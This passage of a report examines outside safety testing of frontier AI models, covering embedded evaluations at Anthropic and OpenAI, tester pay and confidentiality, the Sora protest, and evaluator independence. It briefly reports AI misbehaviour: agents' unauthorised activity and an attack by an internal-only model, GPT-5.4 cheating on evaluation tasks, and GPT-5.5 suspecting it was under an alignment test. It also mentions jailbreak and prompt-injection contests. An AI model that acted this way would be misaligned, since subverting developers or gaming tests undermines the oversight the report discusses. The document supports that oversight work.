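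The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's own version of an index of model capabilities. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. That figure may be lower because Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

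METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

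### Comparing the public report with the private one

The clearest benefit of METR's access was being able to compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal writing. Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models in August, and METR saw a private version.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

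The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial. The public statement was not false, but "not yet" suggests a wider margin than the private figures showed. Testers who had only the finished model could not have discovered this discrepancy.

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. None of this work concerned a particular launch, so METR had no release to change. NPR reports that the findings worried people in the field and led to calls for new regulation.

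### Four agreements at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own program in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company chose Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

| Evaluator | Scale | Question | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
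| Apollo | Six people for four months | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| METR | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how good is its monitoring? | For the first assessment: checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that one run |
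| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | What can the inside of a model reveal about problems in training? | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform |

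Apollo's project follows the design it proposed in September. It will examine four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) counts attempts to tamper with a model's successors as subversion.

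METR may set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. This freedom is useful because OpenAI wants METR to look for failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed, and nobody can list those in advance.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. The work may be useful, but it is closer to consulting than to an independent check. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

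Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment and hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment.

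### What OpenAI may remove from the reports

Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, although OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information.

Even so, a company can weaken an unwelcome finding without breaking such a rule by removing the evidence for it, which leaves a reader who doubts the conclusion with little to examine. METR's report on Anthropic kept its conclusions but lost most of its best evidence, though for reasons unrelated to whether the findings were flattering.

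Apollo tried to deal with this by negotiating what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, including how redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it could not assess. It plans two reports, one on training and the other on testing, internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion.

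Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from the publication of unverified claims, but it also means that an employee's warning could reach the public only as a note that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement.

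Transluce accepted a seemingly more serious restriction. It will have access to at least one internal-only model but may publish results only about released ones. An internal-only model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete findings, but could not publish them.

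### How close to an employee's access

Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Several safety researchers told NPR that the program fell far short of what Altman had promised.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators had a very narrow scope and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots" and pointed out that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack.

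What happened in May makes these objections strong. One team at OpenAI had seen the agents' unauthorised activity, but the people who later needed to know about it did not understand its significance. An evaluator who could read internal messages or talk to that team might have made the connection. With only a list of approved contacts, the evaluator would have had to ask for the right person without knowing who that was.

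OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who led the outside testing of GPT-4 and now leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models."

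OpenAI's position is partly reasonable. Its rivals would value much of what is on its Slack, and it had little experience with outsiders working among its staff. Its evaluators also have much more access than Apollo had when it tested o1. But Altman chose the word "employee", and employees do not usually need permission to talk to their colleagues.

### "One part of one model's training"

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what Apollo could examine. Alexander Meinke, who had led Apollo's study of o1 and was now its head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training." According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called the statement a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company had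 intended to give. He was also disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision while talks continued.

The announcement partly supports Chen's reference to initial access. It divided Apollo's work into two stages and promised only "selected" models and checkpoints for the first. But if Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could examine at most part of its first claim, because it could not learn from one part of one model's training whether models had tried to subvert OpenAI during internal use.

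Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced in November and too little to assess Apollo's claims. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

The dispute shows one benefit of the terms Apollo negotiated. Apollo complained about its access while OpenAI still had time to widen it, whereas METR did not describe the limits on its GPT-4 work in detail until the year after the launch. On 5 December, Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating, and the pilot had not yet produced a report.

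## Pay, confidentiality and the treatment of testers

Apollo had enough standing to negotiate with OpenAI and to complain publicly when it disliked the result. Individual testers have much less leverage. Companies have paid them between nothing and about $100 an hour, and have usually required them to keep what they saw confidential.

### About $100 an hour

Most of the GPT-4 testers Murgia interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If OpenAI paid all 50 testers at that rate, the total would have been $50,000 for 10 hours each, or $200,000 for 40 hours each.

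That estimate covers only the testers' time. OpenAI also needed staff to recruit them, write their instructions and sort through the findings, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that developers with less money may be unable to run such campaigns at scale. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI paid everyone. Nathan Labenz says he worked without pay for what comes to about 700 hours, which would have earned him $70,000 at $100 an hour.

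When OpenAI set up its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it promised to pay members for each project but did not state a rate. At the GPT-4 rate of $100 an hour, a member who worked the suggested minimum of five to ten hours a year would earn $500 to $1,000, which might usefully supplement a professor's salary but is not enough to live on. At the same rate, though, the 9,000 hours of outside work on GPT-5 would have cost $900,000.

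How a company pays testers can matter as much as the amount. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers by the set of conversations, which tempted some of them to repeat themselves. An hourly rate removes that temptation but gives testers no particular reason to work quickly.

### Prizes for breaking a model

Contests pay testers only for results. Gray Swan, a security company, helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release and runs Arena, a public site where people compete to make AI models break their rules. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company opened its largest competition yet in October, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants try to hijack AI agents by prompt injection.

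A contest can attract people no company would have thought to invite, such as the lawyer from Melbourne who was the top performer on the original Arena. But entrants bear the financial risk, because someone who works for a week without finding anything is not paid. Arena's community has about 15,000 members, so an equal split of the $300,000 would give each of them about $20.

The work has also become harder. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in the first contest in September 2024, skilled contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Models are now much more robust, and setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Fredrikson said fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. Gray Swan has responded by offering challenges for beginners, training certificates and a way for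 the best performers to join its real testing work.

Prizes are useful for finding faults, since nobody has to agree in advance on where to look. But they are a poor way to find out whether a safeguard is sound, because contestants have no reason to document failed attacks. The public contest also uses only models with safeguards on. Gray Swan runs some tests of models without safeguards in private arenas, where it vets participants and has them sign non-disclosure agreements.

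### The Sora protest

In November 2024, a group of unpaid testers rebelled against OpenAI. The company had shown clips from its video generator Sora in February but had not released it to the public. It had given about 300 artists the offer of free early access. Elwes, Akten and colleagues wrote in an open letter, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, that OpenAI had promised the artists they would be "early testers, red teamers and creative partners".

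On 26 November, the protesters used their own access to set up a page on Hugging Face where anyone could make videos with Sora, and they posted the letter there. As Goldman (2024) explains in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, they gave others access to the tool, which was much less damaging than leaking the model's code or weights would have been.

In the letter, Elwes and colleagues accused OpenAI of "art washing", or using artists to tell the world that Sora was good for art. They objected that hundreds of people were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion. A few would have their Sora films screened if they won a competition, which the writers called minimal compensation compared with the publicity OpenAI gained. Artists also needed OpenAI's approval before sharing any video.

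The protesters made fairly general demands and did not object to AI art itself. They wanted OpenAI to be more open and friendlier to artists, and to support the arts "beyond PR stunts". They asked toolmakers for fair compensation but named no figure. They also urged artists to switch to open-source video tools and to train models on their own data.

OpenAI shut the page down after three hours by suspending early access for all the artists, including those not involved in the protest. By then, users had made 217 videos, according to *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024).

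An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "temporarily paused" access while it investigated. The spokesperson said that hundreds of artists had helped it choose new features and safeguards, and that taking part was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool". OpenAI promised to keep supporting artists with grants, events and other programs.

That addresses coercion, but the letter's main complaint was that OpenAI profited from the artists' work and reputations without paying them. Paying them would have been cheap, since 300 artists working ten hours each at the GPT-4 testers' rate would have cost $300,000.

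The approval rule was the more serious grievance, because a company that decides what its testers may show can allow praise and block criticism. OpenAI described milder terms, saying that artists only had to use the tool responsibly and keep confidential details to themselves, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI regarded every unreleased video as confidential.

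It is hard to know how many of the 300 agreed with the protest. Seventeen named artists and groups signed the letter at first, along with some anonymous testers. Quartz reported more than 630 signatures by the next morning, but anyone could sign.

OpenAI also had testers other than the artists. The *Sora System Card* describes external red teamers in nine countries who worked on the product from September into December 2024 and tested more than 15,000 outputs. The protesters therefore opened Sora to the public while outsiders were still checking its safeguards. The artists seem to have been partly testers and partly ambassadors, and OpenAI could have avoided some of the resentment by telling them what their role was.

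Elwes writes that the protesters gave up their access to Sora and to any future OpenAI program. The pause soon mattered little to anyone else, because OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT users two weeks later. Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) reports that most of these users could not make videos of people, because OpenAI was still watching for misuse. The company kept using artists to promote the tool. OpenAI's *Minne Atairu & Sora* (2024), dated 9 December, profiles an artist who worked with the model. OpenAI has since withdrawn Sora, which has been unavailable since at least 26 April 2026.

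### What testers may not say

The protest was unusual partly because companies tightly control what early testers say, according to the Washington Post (cited in Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”*). Companies usually do this through non-disclosure agreements, in which testers promise to keep certain information secret. OpenAI told applicants to its network that they could still publish their own research and take other work, but that projects often "remain confidential for an indefinite period".

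In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside assessors. The extracts define confidential information broadly, to include what assessors learn about the company's business and technology, the work they do for it, and the terms of the contract itself. An assessor who agreed to all of these terms could not show others the contract to explain their silence.

The outputs of unreleased models are also confidential, and the extracts count each version and snapshot separately. Outsiders often test checkpoints that are never released, as GPT-4's testers did, so under these terms what they saw could stay secret after the launch.

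Under one extract, the duty of secrecy ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. OpenAI calls the extracts illustrative, and they seem to come from more than one contract, so the limit may not apply to every tester. Two years is also a long time in this field, as OpenAI was about to release o3 two years after it launched GPT-4.

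Under exceptions in the same extract, testers may disclose what a law or court requires, provided they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. They may also include results from the public version of a model in noncommercial research. A tester who finds a fault before launch can therefore repeat the experiment on the released model and publish the result if the fault is still there. If OpenAI has fixed the fault, the tester may have nothing to publish, and the public may never learn who found it.

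OpenAI says the agreements let it share information that assessors need and that it otherwise couldn't give them. Ahmad and colleagues add that publishing a little-known way to get harmful material out of a model could help people misuse it. Both are good reasons to keep a working attack or an unreleased product secret for a while, but much weaker reasons to keep the contract's terms secret, since OpenAI has published parts of its contracts, apparently without harm.

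### Looking at what the model produces

Red teaming can expose people to disturbing material. DALL-E 3's testers, for example, got the model to make sexual images and pictures of self-harm. Ahmad and colleagues write that thinking like an adversary and handling harmful content can make testers less productive or harm them psychologically. They are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups.

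This makes recruitment awkward, because the testers who will recognise prejudice in a model are often the targets of that prejudice, as Boru Gollo's experience with GPT-4 suggests. Confidentiality may add to the strain if testers are unsure whether they can tell a friend or a therapist what they have been reading.

Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent for testers. Consent is easiest to arrange when a campaign has a set subject, because the company can warn testers what they will see. In open-ended probing, nobody can predict what the model will produce, so a warning can only be general and the freedom to stop matters more. Automated testing could reduce how much harmful material testers have to read. Ahmad and colleagues do not estimate how many testers have suffered harm, so their paper is better evidence that OpenAI recognises the danger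 than of how common it is.

### A head start instead of a fee

Unpaid work limits who can take part. Labenz could give OpenAI two months of his time, but few people who need a regular income could do the same. Unpaid testers are therefore likely to be well off or to expect some other benefit.

Early access is one such benefit, and Ahmad and colleagues call the unfair advantage it can bring "picking early winners". Labenz's company, for instance, was an OpenAI customer. The contract extracts prohibit commercial use of the work testers do for OpenAI, but testers still learn what a coming model can do. Ahmad and colleagues say the problem needs attention but offer no specific remedy.

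Paying testers would bring in more people and make them less reliant on such side benefits, but more reliant on the company.

### Taking the company's money

OpenAI offers its outside assessors cash, credits for using its models, or both, and says the payment never depends on the results. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, set out a similar rule in an open letter with more than 100 signatories. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should accept no reward that depends on their findings. It also says AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, or do other significant business with them. An ordinary fee for an evaluation is compatible with these conditions.

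Even a fee that doesn't depend on the result can influence an evaluator, because most evaluators would like to be hired again. The organisations in OpenAI's embedded pilot have handled this in different ways. Apollo has worked for hire, testing Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic, and Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's part in the pilot to contract work. METR and Transluce are taking no money from OpenAI.

METR relies mainly on donations. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from people who work at the leading ones. Its policy on gifts was once less strict. In an earlier post, METR's Beth Barnes wrote that it was open to gifts from some of these employees, though not from senior decision-makers. Refusing this money makes it harder for METR to compete for staff with companies whose pay Barnes described as "skyrocketing".

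METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Barnes acknowledged that this creates a conflicting incentive. A company could withdraw the free access at any time, and METR would then have to pay for access or do less work.

Transluce accepts computing power, devices and desk space from OpenAI for its pilot. It had done no paid evaluations by early November 2026, though its *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows them if Transluce discloses the payment. In 2025, donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue and donations from OpenAI employees made up 6%.

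The donations came without restrictions, and it is not obvious how they would bias Transluce's reports. A donor at OpenAI might prefer a kind report on OpenAI, while a donor at Anthropic might not mind if that report were harsh. Transluce publishes the percentages, so readers can at least take them into account.

Refusing fees also doesn't remove career incentives. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the forum's twelve member organisations are closely tied to the industry through their funders and staff. Page Hedley, for example, runs the evaluator Guidelight and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the forum's standard for independent evaluations, arguing that its check on employment overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator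 might therefore soften a report in the hope of being hired at four times the salary, or just of being invited to the next test.

These pressures are plausible, but that doesn't prove any evaluator has given in to them. Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying a model that Anthropic had hired it to test, and it is now criticising OpenAI in public during a pilot it presumably wants to continue. An organisation afraid to lose a client would do neither. Still, if another evaluator had toned down a report to keep its access, outsiders would probably never find out.

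## Who controls the testing and what may be published

An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the developer for access to the model and permission to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and have substantial leverage over the terms.

### Six questions about independence

A tester's independence depends on at least six things: who selects the tester, who sets the scope, who pays, who can edit or delay the report, who decides on the release, and what protects a tester whose findings displease the company. A tester can be independent in some of these respects but not others. METR, for example, has never taken money from an AI company, but it had no right to tell anyone outside OpenAI what it found in GPT-4.

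The developer has always decided on the model's release. Who controls the testing and what may be published has varied, for example between GPT-4's individual testers and METR or UK AISI.

| | Individual contractor for GPT-4 | METR, a nonprofit | UK AISI, a government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | OpenAI chose each tester | The developer decides whether to let METR in | The developer decides whether to give access |
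| Scope | OpenAI chose the fields, and testers mostly chose their own questions | METR chooses its methods, and the developer chooses what it may see | The institute chooses its tests, and the developer chooses what it may see |
| Funding | OpenAI, in most cases | Mainly donors | Taxpayers |
| Report | OpenAI wrote it | METR writes its own, and the developer may remove confidential material | The institute writes its own, and shares its findings with the developer |
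| Protection | Almost none | Other income and a public reputation | Public funding and official status |

Contractors have the least control. OpenAI could end a tester's access immediately, as it did with Nathan Labenz, and the public would normally learn of a finding only if OpenAI chose to describe it.

Of the external testers, UK AISI could best withstand losing one company's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues put it at more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, compared with 21 to 50 staff at METR. But it works mainly for the government. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives its mission as equipping governments with an understanding of how safe frontier AI systems are, which it could do while publishing very little. It is also unclear how far a company can press the institute to change or delay a report.

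Even when testers are honest, a company can look for one whose methods are likely to suit it. Secret contracts with different terms for each evaluator make this easier. Google DeepMind often mentions outside tests without naming the testers, according to Brundage and colleagues, so readers cannot answer most of the six questions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own association, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate," which leaves each company to decide when that is.

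A developer can also influence the testing method. OpenAI asks outsiders who test its models' abilities to include at least one run using Codex, its coding agent. The request is sensible because a model may do badly in a crude set-up, and evaluators can still add other tests. A company limiting how hard evaluators could push the model would be more worrying.

### The charge of "security theater"

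The 2024 survey *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Michael Feffer and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, examines whether red teaming is security theatre, a precaution that makes people feel safer without protecting them much. It covers six exercises: one each at Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepMind, two at Anthropic, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON.

Researchers found that the goals of red teaming were often vague. Organisers tended to ask for "harmful" behaviour in general and hoped a varied group of testers would explore different risks. Some testers who were short of time instead kept returning to whichever risk was easiest to trigger. But a narrow brief steers testers towards problems the organiser already suspects.

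The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and published every attack in only one, Anthropic's experiment with crowdworkers. Nobody published the full cost of the testing. Developers often gave few details of how they fixed the problems, so outsiders could not judge whether the fixes were sufficient.

All six exercises exposed problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The researchers suggest this is because a company's own staff may never recommend blocking a release, given their conflict of interest, while outsiders might recommend it but usually lack the power to enforce it.

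The survey's conclusion is milder than the phrase "security theater" suggests. It objects to presenting red teaming to regulators as an answer to every risk, but accepts that companies may use it effectively in private. It also notes that every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

That complaint is convincing, but the survey's evidence about releases is weaker. A developer that fixes a fault doesn't need to cancel the launch, so six releases out of six could mean that the testing worked or that it didn't matter. To tell the difference, readers would need to know what result would have stopped each launch. Labenz asked OpenAI this about GPT-4 and got no answer. UK AISI's later work on ChatGPT agent is much harder to dismiss as theatre, because the institute had a definite target and OpenAI patched all seven universal jailbreaks that the institute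 found.

The researchers propose questions for organisers to answer. Before the exercise, organisers should state how much risk is acceptable and what would count as success. Afterwards, they should say who will fix the problems and who is accountable if nobody does.

Two papers from 2025 address how tests are reported. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, proposes a standard for describing chemical and biological tests, covering what each test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected decisions. *Audit Cards* warns that even a rigorous evaluation can mislead if the report is selective, and that companies have strong incentives to influence what the report includes.

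### OpenAI's approval before publication

OpenAI published its rules for outside assessors in November 2025. By default, assessors get models that are ready or nearly ready for public release. OpenAI gives them further access, such as to a helpful-only model, when a test requires it. It reviews and approves what they publish, and says it does so to protect confidential information and check facts.

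The contract extracts give the company more power than those two purposes need. An assessor who wants to publish research must submit it to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure." The extract doesn't list grounds for refusal or set a deadline for OpenAI's reply. In principle, OpenAI could delay a critical report until after the launch, when it would be less useful. Outsiders can't tell whether this has happened, because the assessor would probably have to keep the dispute confidential too.

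A right to comment would serve OpenAI's stated purposes nearly as well. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a company correct factual errors, respond to draft conclusions, and put its objections on the record. Independent arbitrators could settle disputes over redactions. Another partial remedy is to let an outsider read the unredacted document, as METR has done with a company's safety document. METR could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

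OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its experiments rather than run their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained a version to be dangerous so it could estimate what a malicious user could achieve in areas such as biology and hacking. Few outside groups had the equipment to repeat the experiment. Over several weeks, reviewers examined the methods and results, and their advice changed the final training procedure. OpenAI published the recommendations it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

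Readers can trace the reviewers' influence on gpt-oss more easily than testers' influence on most launches. But the reviewers had less freedom, because OpenAI had already chosen the question and run the experiments.

### What secrecy protects

Secrecy keeps attackers from getting working jailbreaks and weapons questions. It also keeps test questions out of later models' training data. A model that had seen the questions could score highly just by remembering the answers.

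According to a summary by UK AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withhold dangerous data and the details of jailbreaks.

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, shows developers its reports before publication. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information, but they may not have a result removed because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. This is a better rule than OpenAI's general right of approval because it separates information that would help an attacker or a competitor from information that would merely embarrass the company.

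It can be hard to agree on which results should stay confidential. A developer may sincerely believe that a poor result is commercially sensitive, and an evaluator that disagrees still has to decide whether to publish it and risk losing access to the developer's models.

### What evaluators gain by cooperating

Most evaluators have only the access an ordinary customer has. Those on good terms with a developer can get much more. UK AISI needed OpenAI's help to test ChatGPT agent's safeguards one by one, and OpenAI has let METR and Apollo see its models' reasoning since GPT-5.

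Cooperation hasn't prevented evaluators from publishing unwelcome results. OpenAI itself cites three examples from tests of its recent models:

- METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After discounting runs in which the model had cheated, it cut the estimate to about six.
- Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment.
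- UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied.

The finding about GPT-5.5's suspicions is perhaps the most telling, because Apollo could have reported the reassuring answers without the reasoning that cast doubt on them.

These examples can't show how often a company's review keeps an awkward finding from being published, and none of the three is advice against a release. Apollo did advise against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic published that advice, but only after changing the model.

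### Testing without an invitation

Researchers who test a public model on their own initiative choose their own questions and don't need anyone's approval to publish. Their work is also useful because, as Longpre and colleagues argue, developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a model in ways its developers never considered. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves."

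Uninvited researchers may have to break the company's terms of use. To find out whether a developer detects abusive accounts, a researcher has to behave like an abuser, and the test only works if the company has not agreed to leave that account alone. The researcher could lose the account or face legal action.

A safe harbour is a promise that people who test AI systems in good faith will not be penalised for it. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to offer targeted safe harbours to researchers and auditors who follow established good practice. Without that condition, the promise could also protect someone who caused real harm and called it research.

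Reporting a flaw can be risky too. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that only three accept anonymous reports, including Anthropic's but not Google's or OpenAI's. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know about the existing reporting options.

A safe harbour would do little for testing before a launch, when researchers need the developer's permission anyway.

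### A small world

Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably only a few hundred people work full time on specialist safety evaluation of the most advanced models. Many of them know one another, and some have worked for the companies they now assess.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for more outside auditing, which some of its co-authors' employers would be well placed to do. The co-authors include Miles Brundage, who helped write OpenAI's risk document for DALL-E 2 and now works at AVERI, a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum; José Hernández-Orallo, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI; and staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce. These ties don't make the argument wrong. People with this experience know what to ask a developer for, but they also have colleagues and careers to consider.

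Share ownership is the easiest conflict of interest to regulate. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares directly in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Former employees may find it hard to comply quickly, because shares in a private company are difficult to sell. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. If the waiting period would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical job under someone else's direction.

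Apollo Research removes staff from any evaluation of a company in which they have a financial interest, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

Friendships are harder to regulate than shares or donations, since no register is likely to list them. A friendship could make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass a former colleague, but it could also lead that colleague to mention a problem the evaluator would otherwise have missed. There is little evidence on how much friendships affect results. The best protection is probably to publish enough of the method for a stranger to check it.

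### The evaluators' own rules

Evaluators have written several sets of rules, mostly on different questions. The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions cover money and ownership, and Transluce's independence policy relies on disclosure. The principles Apollo Research published in September 2026 cover the evaluation itself, in which evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims.

The forum also has a general standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and lets them choose their own methods. SecureBio includes its ban on removing unfavourable results in its account of how it applies AEF-1.

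Evaluators disagree most clearly about fees. METR takes no money from AI companies, whereas Apollo Research generally asks for the market rate. Apollo reasons that evaluation should grow into an established industry, where work is normally paid. It accepts contract payments from the companies it evaluates but refuses their grants and investments. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose.

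None of these rules binds a developer, which can look for an evaluator that asks for less. Even an evaluator with high standards may compromise to get access. Apollo went ahead with its pilot at OpenAI although it had said the terms fell short of its standards.

### The lesson of Enron

Financial auditors have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. A company pays an accounting firm to check its accounts, and investors rely on the firm's opinion although they did not hire it. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Andersen risked losing both fees if it displeased Enron, and it was auditing some work it had helped design.

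Whoever checks an AI developer's safety claims should not also sell it other services. By that standard, Goodfire should not judge whether the fixes resulting from OpenAI's pilot succeeded, because its role in the pilot is close to consulting.

Accountants routinely examine secret information and publish conclusions about it, which suggests that confidentiality need not prevent AI evaluators from publishing credible reports. Accountants also worry about depending on one client, and a common warning level is when that client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An AI evaluator would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15%, but CAISI, for example, has testing agreements with only five developers. Evaluators could take on customers outside this group, or regulators could accept a higher limit.

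US law requires companies with publicly traded shares to have their accounts audited, so a company that dismisses its auditor must find another, whereas an AI developer that falls out with an evaluator can often do without one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to obtain independent evaluations, but signing it is voluntary, and the requirement depends partly on whether signatories can find a qualified assessor.

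Financial auditors work to detailed common standards, and since the Enron scandal an oversight board has inspected those who audit publicly traded US companies. AI evaluators have no comparable board and no agreed definition of a safe model. Copying the financial system would not solve everything, since financial audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. The public often expects more of an audit than it can deliver, so METR had good reason to reject the word "audited" for its early work on GPT-4.

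Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust, and a project might cost $300,000 to $600,000. From the third level up, they say, someone other than the company must fund the audit. The money could come from insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk, or from a levy on the industry. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, starting with the members of the Frontier Model Forum. Assessors would then be less likely to lose fees for writing harsh reports, provided the developers did not decide who received the money.

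Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards such alternatives by the end of 2026. Under the White House accord, the companies are instead due to hire their own auditors by 31 December.

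## What outside testing has left uncovered

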